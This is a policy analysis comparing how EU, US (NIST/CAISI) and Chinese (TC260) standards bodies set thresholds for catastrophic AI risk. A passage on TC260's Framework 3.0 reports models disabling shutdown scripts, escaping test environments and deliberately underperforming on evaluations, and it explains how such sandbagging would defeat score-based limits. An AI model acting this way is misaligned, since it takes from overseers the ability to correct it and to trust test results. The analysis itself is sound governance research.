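In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 law that governs European standardisation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) sets out the main changes. Requests for standards would have clearer deadlines, and the new law would clarify when the Commission may fall back on common specifications. The Commission could also accept technical specifications from outside the European system under certain conditions, and let other standards organisations contribute to urgent or highly specialised work. Interim texts could help companies show that they comply while the full standard was still being written.

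The proposal would also give European and national standards bodies stronger duties to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part effectively, and would add new transparency and accountability requirements. Anyone could read standards developed under EU law for free in dedicated online repositories, which would put recent court rulings into legislation. Adach also lists a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation as parts of the proposal.

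The Commission estimates that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. EN 18286, which became known for its delays, took about three years and five months under the existing law, so even the improved average would be longer. Four years is tolerable for a standard on toys or lifts, but a test of what AI models can do would probably be obsolete before it was finished. This is a strong reason to use interim texts for the test method and keep the level of tolerable risk in law.

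Deadlines could be more credible if the Commission used common specifications more widely. CEN and CENELEC currently lose little by being late, because the Commission has preferred to wait. If they expected the Commission to write the text itself, they would have a reason to finish, and members blocking agreement would have a reason to compromise. This depends on the Commission having enough staff to write the specifications.

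Admitting other organisations is riskier when a standard sets a catastrophic-risk threshold. The developers of the most advanced models know more about testing them than most national standards bodies do, and an industry consortium could probably produce a method within months. But its members would be the companies the threshold is meant to restrain, and consumer groups might have no seat in it. The conditions for accepting outside work therefore matter a great deal.

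CEN and CENELEC have a stake in the proposal because it could bring them competitors for the Commission's requests and reduce their sales income. OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal, and Adach expects open-source organisations to benefit significantly.

Small firms were more guarded. The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which Small Business Standards and two other business associations published on 3 December, supports the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small companies. The deadlines matter to them because a company with one part-time expert will find it harder than a multinational to keep up with a faster committee.

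CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* summarises the position that ANEC, the consumer organisation, took before the proposal appeared. ANEC wanted focused amendments rather than an overhaul, and it warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness, transparency or quality. It also asked for a permanent assessment team inside the Commission with experts from several disciplines. On access, it would have accepted controlled, read-only copies, which is less than the Commission later offered.

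ANEC also argued that standardisation must remain a technical tool that follows political decisions, and that the Commission's requests therefore need to be clearer. Parliament and the member states now have to examine the proposal. They could write that principle into the regulation by forbidding the Commission to request a standard that sets a level of catastrophic risk unless legislation already states the level or the criteria for it. The restriction would also need to cover any outside organisation whose specifications the Commission accepts, because otherwise a developer consortium could set the level.

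## NIST guidance on AI misuse and its exposure to politics

The most detailed official advice on catastrophic AI misuse in the United States comes from NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary, so American voters have indirect control over NIST that Europeans lack over CEN. Since 2023, two presidents have used their authority to steer NIST in different directions.

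### An agency that cannot regulate

NIST calls itself a non-regulatory agency. It runs laboratories, maintains the country's reference measurements and publishes guidance. Federal agencies must follow some of its computer security standards, but NIST cannot fine an AI developer or block a model. A developer could ignore all of its advice on biological misuse without breaking any law.

NIST's guidance gains force when other institutions use it. A legislature can reward companies that follow it, as Texas has done. A government department can write it into a contract, and a court can treat it as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

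Congress has also steered federal agencies towards private standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which became law in March 1996, requires agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. OMB's Circular A-119 requires a consensus body to have open participation, a balance of interests, due process and a way to appeal. NIST still refers to the country's "private sector-led approach" in a report on how to evaluate AI standards.

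As an exception, the circular leaves agencies the authority to decide what level of risk is acceptable, but OMB encourages them to use consensus standards for the tests that show whether a product meets that level. This is close to the division of labour that ANEC wants in Europe. But the rule works only if there is a regulator to set the level, and Congress has not given any agency that job for AI models. NIST can recommend a level but cannot impose one.

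### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, two years after Congress ordered it. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation assigns responsibilities, works out where a system will operate and whom it could harm, tests the system, and then decides what to do about the risks.

NIST deliberately did not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. It describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and says that laws and social norms can influence this readiness.

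In the framework, NIST advises organisations to stop developing and deploying an AI system that presents an unacceptable level of risk until they can manage that risk. It gives the presence of catastrophic risks as an example. This is strong advice for a voluntary guide, but NIST doesn't say how likely a catastrophe must be for the advice to apply. A developer that estimated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack could conclude that a catastrophic risk was present and stop, or that the chance was too small to count and carry on.

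### Thresholds in the two drafts of AI 800-1

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Department of Commerce to write guidelines on how developers should test their most powerful models. NIST gave the work to its new US AI Safety Institute. NIST released the first draft, NIST AI 800-1, on 26 July 2024 for comment until 9 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

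AI 800-1 covers "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten public safety. One such task is making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. The guidelines concern deliberate misuse, not accidents.

The first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) advised developers to identify a level of misuse risk they consider unacceptable, then define a threshold for each "threat profile", a description of who might misuse the model and how. It advised them to consider how far the model would reduce the cost of an attack, increase the number of people able to carry one out, or increase the damage. They should also weigh the model's benefits and take account of the law.

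The institute advised developers to adjust or halt development if the risk from a stolen model exceeded their thresholds, and to widen access to a model only when its misuse risk was within their tolerance. But developers set every threshold themselves, and could revise one if they came to expect greater benefits from the model. A company that had promised to withhold any model scoring above 45% on the biological-weapons test could raise that limit to 60% because the next model looked more useful, and still be following the draft.

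The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) removed the practice of naming an unacceptable level of risk. It instead advises developers to match safeguards to the capabilities they expect a model to have, considering costs, benefits and "organizational risk tolerances".

| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
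| Unacceptable risk | Developer names a level and sets a threshold for each threat profile | Developer matches safeguards to capabilities |
| Release | Only if the risk is within the developer's tolerance; otherwise modify, delay or cancel | If the developer cannot adequately manage the risk, it decides whether to modify or delay |
| Halting development | Until the risk of theft is within the developer's thresholds | Until the developer adequately manages the risk of unauthorised access |
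| People who attack the safeguards in tests | Independent outside experts | Independence is one factor to consider |
| Capability tests | Use a reasonably optimised system | Maximise the model's performance |
| Who chooses the tolerable level | The developer | The developer |

The difference matters most to outsiders trying to hold a company to its commitments. Under the first draft, a developer might have written that it would not release a model scoring above 60% without extra safeguards, and a journalist could have compared the next model's score with that figure. Under the second, the developer could write that a model with advanced biology skills would get a stronger filter, which leaves much more room to dispute whether it kept its promise. Developers should still record why they judged a release to be within their tolerance, but they no longer have to write down a threshold beforehand.

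The second draft was weaker in some places but stronger in others. The institute advised testers to get the best performance possible from a model by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training it further. A developer following this advice could not rely on a low score from a single attempt without tools. The institute also added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks.

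Both drafts also make a less obvious choice about risk: the developer counts only the danger its model adds to the tools attackers already have, including other AI models. If a developer tolerates an increase of three percentage points in a novice's chance of making a pathogen, five successive models could each add two points without exceeding the limit, though together they would add ten. Measured from a world without AI, the later models would exceed it, and nothing in virology determines which baseline is right.

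### Who influenced the second draft

People could comment on the drafts without joining a committee or paying dues. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits feedback from more than 70 experts. Schuett, Williams and colleagues commented on the first draft for the Oxford non-profit GovAI, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The civil liberties group CDT (2025) responded to the second draft, as did public-health specialists in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Neither these groups nor any company had a vote.

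The software industry's trade association, SIIA, stressed that no one could measure misuse risk well, and asked the institute to label a practice "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance to offer. A note in the second draft has a similar effect, acknowledging that the state of the science may prevent developers from fully achieving some objectives, in which case the recommended practices mainly help them make progress. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked the institute to distinguish predictable risks from those that depend on context.

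Groups with different aims were pleased with the result. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stronger regulation, also welcomed changes that matched its earlier feedback. The institute may have found common ground, or each group may have focused on the changes it liked.

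These statements do not show who persuaded the institute to drop the explicit thresholds, or whether anyone did. But researchers have a good chance of finding out, because both drafts are free online and the public can request the comments under freedom of information law.

### A change of president

The Center for AI Policy dates the second draft to 15 January 2025. Donald Trump took office five days later and revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day. NIST had therefore removed the thresholds while Biden was still president.

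NIST could have finished AI 800-1 anyway, because it had also based the document on an act of Congress, the same one that ordered the risk management framework. The comment period ran until 15 March as planned, but no final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, more than two years after the first draft.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, and its web page on the plan, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, presents AI as a race for global dominance.

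The plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk management framework. This is a clear case of elected officials telling a technical agency which harms its guidance may mention. However, none of these subjects concerns how much risk of mass death to accept, and the plan kept CAISI's testing of advanced models for national security dangers. The instruction had little visible effect at first. The 2023 version of the framework was still in place in April 2026, with no revised draft, according to AI Era's online tracker, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2026).

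A later executive order could reduce the influence of NIST's guidance without changing its text. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes a December 2025 order on federal pre-emption of state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but if Congress or the courts set such laws aside, developers would lose some of the legal benefits of following NIST's guidance.

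### A secret threshold and a new name

In early 2026 CAISI was still writing guidance on test methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, with comments due by 31 March. In February CAISI also started an initiative on standards for AI agents, with industry in the lead.

The White House then took up thresholds itself and turned to other agencies. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump rejected a draft order on 21 May, hours before the planned signing, reportedly after former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. On 2 June, Trump signed a reduced version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It opens with a refusal to hold back AI companies through "overly burdensome regulation".

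The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the NSA administers the tests, and the government manages a voluntary pre-release review of models. The order expressly states that it creates no licensing or permit requirement (Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

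The threshold therefore only identifies which models deserve attention, as the EU's 10^25 line does. The EU's figure is public, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House announced it had met the 1 August deadline for the review framework without disclosing the contents or who had seen them. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

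Meanwhile, CAISI had become unstable. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

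On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised cooperation rather than regulation (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump also backed industry self-regulation and promised to officially rename artificial intelligence (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

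On 9 November, 41 days after the White House event, NIST (2026) used the new term in a draft classification of attacks on "SI systems". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, but the draft covers attacks on present-day systems. The change of label does little harm to a list of attacks, but it shows how quickly a president's preference can change the wording of a scientific report.

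The centre still works on measurement. On 28 October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test as a tool to help government agencies judge models. The partnership gives a private company some of the influence that comes with writing a test, and Meta, which develops large models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

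NIST released the draft most relevant to the biological-weapons example on 24 November. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) seeks comments until 22 February 2027 on how to evaluate uplift, the extra help a model gives its users. The announcement's title and number, SP 2400-801, don't show whether the draft replaces AI 800-1. A developer following advice on measuring uplift could learn that its model raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 15%, but it would still have to decide whether that was too much.

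### Democratic control or political interference?

Supporters of this steering can point out that the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and that Trump repealed it after winning the election. No standards committee can show that voters had so direct a say in its work. Biden's order was also one president's decision, so it would be inconsistent to treat the resulting guidance as purely scientific and the reversal as merely political. According to Schmidt, people accept independent bodies partly because elected politicians can change them.

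But voters give a president only a very general instruction. Nobody voted on whether the centre should publish its test results, or on a 45% or 60% pass mark. If BGR's account is right, an adviser's late objection was enough to stop an order the president was about to sign, whereas a parliament would at least have debated it in public.

The case for independence is that NIST's measurements are useful because laboratories in Ohio and Japan can trust that a kilogram does not depend on who won an election. Test results for AI models need the same trust. Suppose a developer reports a score of 52% and the centre's staff find 67%. If the centre's result has not been published, outsiders cannot tell whether officials suppressed it, delayed it or never ran the test, and they would trust the centre less even if nobody had altered a number.

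This confidence may be at risk. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes critics who fear that the centre might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. The story gives no example of an altered finding. It also reports the opposing view that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. That hope is reasonable, since the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

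The two positions conflict less if politicians control the level of risk and experts control the measurements. A president or, better, Congress may decide that the country will accept more risk for faster progress, and voters can punish that decision. Neither should decide whether a model scored 52% or 67%. By this standard, revoking Biden's order was a legitimate use of political power, whether or not it was wise. Silence about how safely models perform is much harder to defend, because it deprives voters of the evidence they need to judge the politicians' choice.

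The secret cyber threshold is a harder case because officials who answer to an elected president set it. The pass mark could be published even though the test questions need to stay secret. If voters cannot see the threshold, they cannot tell whether it is reckless and have little chance to hold the president responsible for it. Members of Congress with access to classified material could partly make up for this.

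NIST's history is another reason not to treat these three years as typical. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, under Barack Obama. Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in 2017, and NIST issued major updates under both Trump and Biden. The framework went through two changes of party with far less upheaval than at CAISI. A president can plainly redirect NIST, but estimating how often that happens would require comparing many of its programmes. AI may be unusual because both parties made it a campaign issue.

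### Would a private body be safer?

A threshold in an international standard would be more stable than one in NIST guidance, and that stability would help developers who plan several years ahead. No president can dismiss the chair of an ISO committee or rename the committee's subject within six weeks. ISO's enquiry ballot alone lasts 12 weeks, and a change sought by one government would need support from many others.

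The same features protect the committee from the public. If an ISO committee adopted a reckless pass mark, Americans could not vote anyone out. The United States would have one vote among many, and it would be cast by ANSI, the private organisation that holds the American membership, rather than by the government. In other countries the state may control the national body directly, so a private international committee can still include government representatives.

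An episode in cryptography suggests that private standards bodies can also be subject to the influence that people fear at NIST. In 2006 NIST recommended a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. ISO, a private international body, had also included it in a standard. Cryptographers warned in 2007 that whoever chose the generator's constants could have built in a way to predict its output. NIST withdrew its recommendation after press reports in 2013, based on documents from Edward Snowden, suggested that the NSA had done so. In this case, NIST's public standing as a government agency gave it a strong reason to correct the mistake.

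NIST may also look more political than ISO because its conduct is easier to observe. Journalists can date each order, resignation and name change, and anyone can find the missing thresholds by comparing the two drafts of AI 800-1. If a large company persuaded an ISO working group to delete a threshold from an early draft, the public would probably never learn that it had been there.

Congress could keep the advantages of a public body and reduce its exposure to politics. It could give the centre's director a fixed term, require the centre to publish its results with only dangerous details removed, and write the tolerable level of risk into a statute. A later president could still ask Congress to change the level, but would have to do so openly and could not get the same result by withholding a report.

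## State-directed AI standards in China

China's main committee for AI safety standards, TC260, works alongside a regulator that can block a chatbot's public release, whereas NIST can only advise American developers. TC260 has also published numerical pass marks for AI models, which neither NIST nor CEN has done. The marks mostly concern forbidden speech rather than catastrophic risks, but they show how a state-run body sets a threshold and how that threshold comes to bind companies.

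### A committee chaired by the regulator

TC260 dates from April 2002, according to UNIDIR's *Cyber Policy Portal Database*. It belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, which manages national standards and is part of the market regulator. The Administration and the regulator issue the finished standards.

TC260's political direction comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A meeting agenda published by SESEC (2026), a project that tracks Chinese standards for European standards bodies, lists TC260's chairman as Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, and place TC260 under it. China therefore already has an arrangement similar to one that some European academics want, in which the European Commission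 would preside over the drafting of digital standards.

Companies still do much of the drafting. China's national standard on generative AI, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 41 drafting organisations. By my count, 23 of them (56%) are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which is almost exactly the share that Corporate Europe Observatory found on JTC 21. The rest are universities, laboratories and state bodies, including an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, with no consumer groups among them.

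Foreign firms can join too. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that TC260 set up a working group on AI security in spring 2026, and that its 89 members include the Chinese units of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. The director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory chairs the group.

### Pass marks for chatbots

TC260 circulated a preliminary draft of its requirements for generative AI in October 2023 and published TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* as a technical document in February 2024. A draft national standard followed in May, as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) records. The final standard, GB/T 45654, appeared in April 2025 and took effect that November. It contains these levels:

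| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Level | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not fixed | No more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content | Requirement |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks | Requirement |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | Appendix, for reference |
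| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | Appendix, for reference |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | Appendix, for reference |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused | Appendix, for reference |

This is a complete threshold, with a measure, a test method and a level. It limits both how often a chatbot answers questions it should refuse and how often it refuses questions it should answer, so a chatbot that refused every question would fail. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

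The standard defines acceptable content through a list of 31 risks. The first is incitement to subvert state power, and others include discrimination, copyright and privacy violations, and inaccuracy. The list does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or loss of human control over AI. A tester could include a question about making a pathogen under "promotion of terrorism or extremism", but the list does not require one.

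Even if the tester did ask, the overall pass mark could hide dangerous answers. The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on terrorism and extremism. At those minimums, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of the 50. A model could answer all 25 dangerously, answer everything else safely, and score 97.5%. A single average suits a regulator concerned with the general tone of a chatbot's output, but a limit on catastrophic misuse would need a separate pass mark for each danger.

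The standard also has assessors write their own questions. Two assessors could apply the same 90% threshold to questions of different difficulty, making one assessment stricter than the other. The standard gives no reason for choosing 90% rather than 80% or 99%.

### How a recommended standard becomes compulsory

Under Chinese law, national standards are either mandatory, with the prefix GB, or recommended, with the prefix GB/T. Companies must follow mandatory standards but may in principle ignore recommended ones, such as GB/T 45654.

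The legal obligation comes from a separate regulation, the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services. Under the Measures, a provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Measures do not contain the pass marks. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes TC260's requirements as supporting documents that supply the practical detail, and the national standard supports registration, testing and evaluation, according to its introduction. A company that wants to launch a chatbot therefore has a strong reason to reach 90%, because the officials who handle its registration can refer to that figure.

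The Chinese standard has a stronger effect than Europe's presumption of conformity, which lets companies prove their safety by other means. A Chinese company may also be free to do so, but it would have to persuade the regulator whose deputy director chairs the committee that wrote the standard.

China could use its existing registration process to enforce a catastrophic-risk threshold, but the standard covers only services offered to the public. A developer that used a dangerous model only internally would have no such service to assess, even though thieves could still steal the model.

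It is also hard to know how strictly officials apply the marks. The Georgetown University researchers who published the English translation doubt that the more demanding parts are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. An official at the CAC's data and technology centre lent this some support in September 2026, saying that routine professional testing of safety guardrails was still lacking, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio. Records of how many services failed, and on which questions, would be better evidence than either opinion.

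### Catastrophic risk in the governance frameworks

TC260 addresses catastrophic risk in a separate, non-binding series, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September since 2024.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also describes a future AI that copies itself, acquires outside resources and tries to seize control from humans. The framework says developers should keep sensitive weapons data out of training sets. It also says the authorities should register systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached "a certain threshold", but it does not specify the threshold.

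Version 2.0 went further on both dangers. Sheehan and Singer point to its warning that terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge through models that look up outside documents, and to its proposal for "circuit breakers" that would let people halt a system in an extreme situation. It also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme high-level and rather bureaucratic. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn it into a formal standard.

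TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, broke out of test environments into real outside systems, or deliberately performed worse when they detected an evaluation. Deliberate underperformance could undermine any limit based on test scores. A model that could score 75% on a biological-weapons test, but recognised the test and scored 50%, would stay under a 60% limit.

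Version 3.0 also calls for active study of consensus criteria for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, which suggests that the committee had not yet agreed on them.

| Text | Covers weapons misuse or loss of control | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654 (2025) | Neither by name | Numerical levels for content |
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | Both | Principles and an unspecified registration threshold |
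| Framework 2.0 (2025) | Both | Principles and five named grades |
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Both | Principles, grading and a call to study criteria for catastrophe |

So TC260 has set numerical limits for the risks that most worry the state politically. Sheehan and Singer similarly argue that China's binding AI rules have mainly served to control politically sensitive content. TC260 probably also chose these risks because testers can count forbidden sentences, while there is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to escaping control.

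The frameworks may still acquire some force. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed on state television, said that regulators could use version 3.0 as a ruler to measure companies, even though it is not mandatory (杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces the interview). Because version 3.0 sets no numerical thresholds, officials who used it this way would have a lot of discretion. Two inspectors could disagree about whether the same model's safeguards match its risk, and the company could not cite a figure in its defence.

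### The mandatory standards of 2026

The CAC is now moving from recommended to mandatory standards. In spring 2026, TC260's AI security group discussed a mandatory standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software. SESEC reports that the CAC proposed the standard and that China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is leading the drafting. The draft covers human intervention in high-risk operations, continuous monitoring and emergency shutdown. These required safeguards are relevant to loss of control, but they don't set a limit on how much risk may remain.

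Some participants objected that the definition of an agent was unclear, that the technology was immature, and that binding rules could hold back innovation. The report does not identify these participants or record whether the drafters changed anything in response.

The other mandatory standard concerns chatbots that imitate human companions. The CAC issued a regulation on these services in April 2026, which SESEC judged made the standard inevitable. The drafters now have to revise their text to fit the regulation, and the working group's leaders expect approval in April 2027. Members could argue about how to classify services or how to delete a chatbot's memories of a user, but the regulator had already decided that there would be a standard.

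### Compared with a private consensus body

| | TC260 | CEN-CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a standard | The committee and its members; the CAC has proposed mandatory ones | National members and others; the Commission by formal request |
| Who can stop it | The state agencies that issue it | National members, by weighted vote |
| Public comment | Yes, on drafts | Yes, for 12 weeks |
| Price of the text | GB/T 45654 is free online | Buyers pay, or ask the Commission for a copy |
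| Who drafted it | Organisations and people named in GB/T 45654 | No published list for JTC 21 |
| Time taken | About 18 months from first draft to national standard | Three years and five months from request to citation for EN 18286 |
| Who answers for the level | The CAC and the market regulator, to the country's leaders | National bodies to their members; the Commission for citing it |

TC260 is more open than many Europeans might expect. Anyone can download GB/T 45654 and see which organizations helped write it. But the list doesn't show who wrote which clause, so readers cannot tell whether DeepSeek or a police institute asked for the 5% limit on wrongful refusals.

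TC260 also moved quickly. It had a usable technical document four months after its preliminary draft, and companies could work with that while the national standard went through public comment. The European Commission did not propose similar interim texts until October 2026. This speed is a considerable advantage for a test of dangerous capabilities. But the comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, because EN 18286 covers a company's whole management system and had to follow a law that was still changing.

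The public record does not show how hard anyone can push back against the regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the drafting of the first framework consensus-driven, and the CAC's announcements name companies and research institutes among the contributors. This could mean that they really bargained, or that companies agreed to what the regulator wanted. Minutes or successive drafts with the comments attached could show which happened.

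### Clear responsibility, little independent challenge

The best argument for the Chinese system is that everybody knows who is responsible. A 60% pass mark on a biological-weapons test, for example, would plainly be the government's choice. The CAC's deputy director chairs the committee, and the CAC proposes mandatory standards and can apply them through its registration system, so it could not easily blame anyone else if a standard let developers tolerate too much risk. In Europe, the Commission and the standards bodies could each blame the other.

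State control also answers the objection to private delegation raised in cases such as *Meroni* and *Carter Coal*, because the body that decides how much risk the public must bear is part of the state. That body does not have to let developers set the acceptable level.

Accountability requires knowing who made a decision, but also that somebody can question and penalise them. The CAC answers to the Communist Party's leaders, who can dismiss its officials, but the people at risk cannot vote those leaders out. A Chinese citizen who thought the 60% figure reckless could comment on the draft, but would have no obvious next step if the committee rejected the comment.

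A lack of outside critics affects the quality of a threshold as well as its legitimacy. There appears to be no outside investigation of TC260 comparable to those of ACGIH and JTC 21. Anyone who criticized TC260 would also be challenging a regulator that polices political speech, so a virologist who thought a pass mark was too lax would have good reason not to say so.

The government also has its own interests. Version 3.0 of the framework makes promoting AI innovation the top priority, and Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing currently gives more weight to development than to risk. A state-owned company is leading the work on agents. This resembles the Amtrak case, in which a public body wrote rules for an industry where it also competed.

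Some of those interests favour strict limits. As Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control, and few governments care more about control. A Chinese limit on that danger could therefore be stricter than any a committee of companies would accept. But TC260's documents don't show whether the public would have chosen it.

### Could Chinese thresholds travel?

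China is active in international standards work. SESEC reports that China led the work on ISO/IEC 27553-2, a security standard published in 2025. A Huawei executive has chaired the ISO/IEC committee on AI. More than 30 foreign experts from ISO/IEC committees joined over 900 Chinese participants at TC260's meeting in Kunming in September 2025. In 2026 TC260 created a study group whose tasks include promoting Chinese proposals abroad.

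China would find it hard to get other countries to adopt its existing pass marks. It has one vote among many at ISO, and few other countries would want a standard that measures safety partly by whether a chatbot insults China's national image. They could more easily adopt the test method, since minimum sample sizes, monthly updates to the questions and a separate check for excessive refusals would also suit a country that forbids quite different content.

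A threshold on engineered pandemics would have a better chance of international adoption than one on speech, because every government has reason to fear such pandemics. If TC260 had a tested method and a figure while other countries were still debating, its text could become the first draft of an international standard. Other countries could change the figure, but negotiations would start from the CAC's number.

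Chinese standards can also spread abroad without a vote. Developers train models to pass GB/T 45654 and some publish the weights, so users in other countries receive models shaped by the standard. This route is unreliable for safety because users can remove the safeguards, which Framework 3.0 lists as a weakness of open models. For example, a user who wanted help with a pathogen could retrain the model until it stopped refusing.
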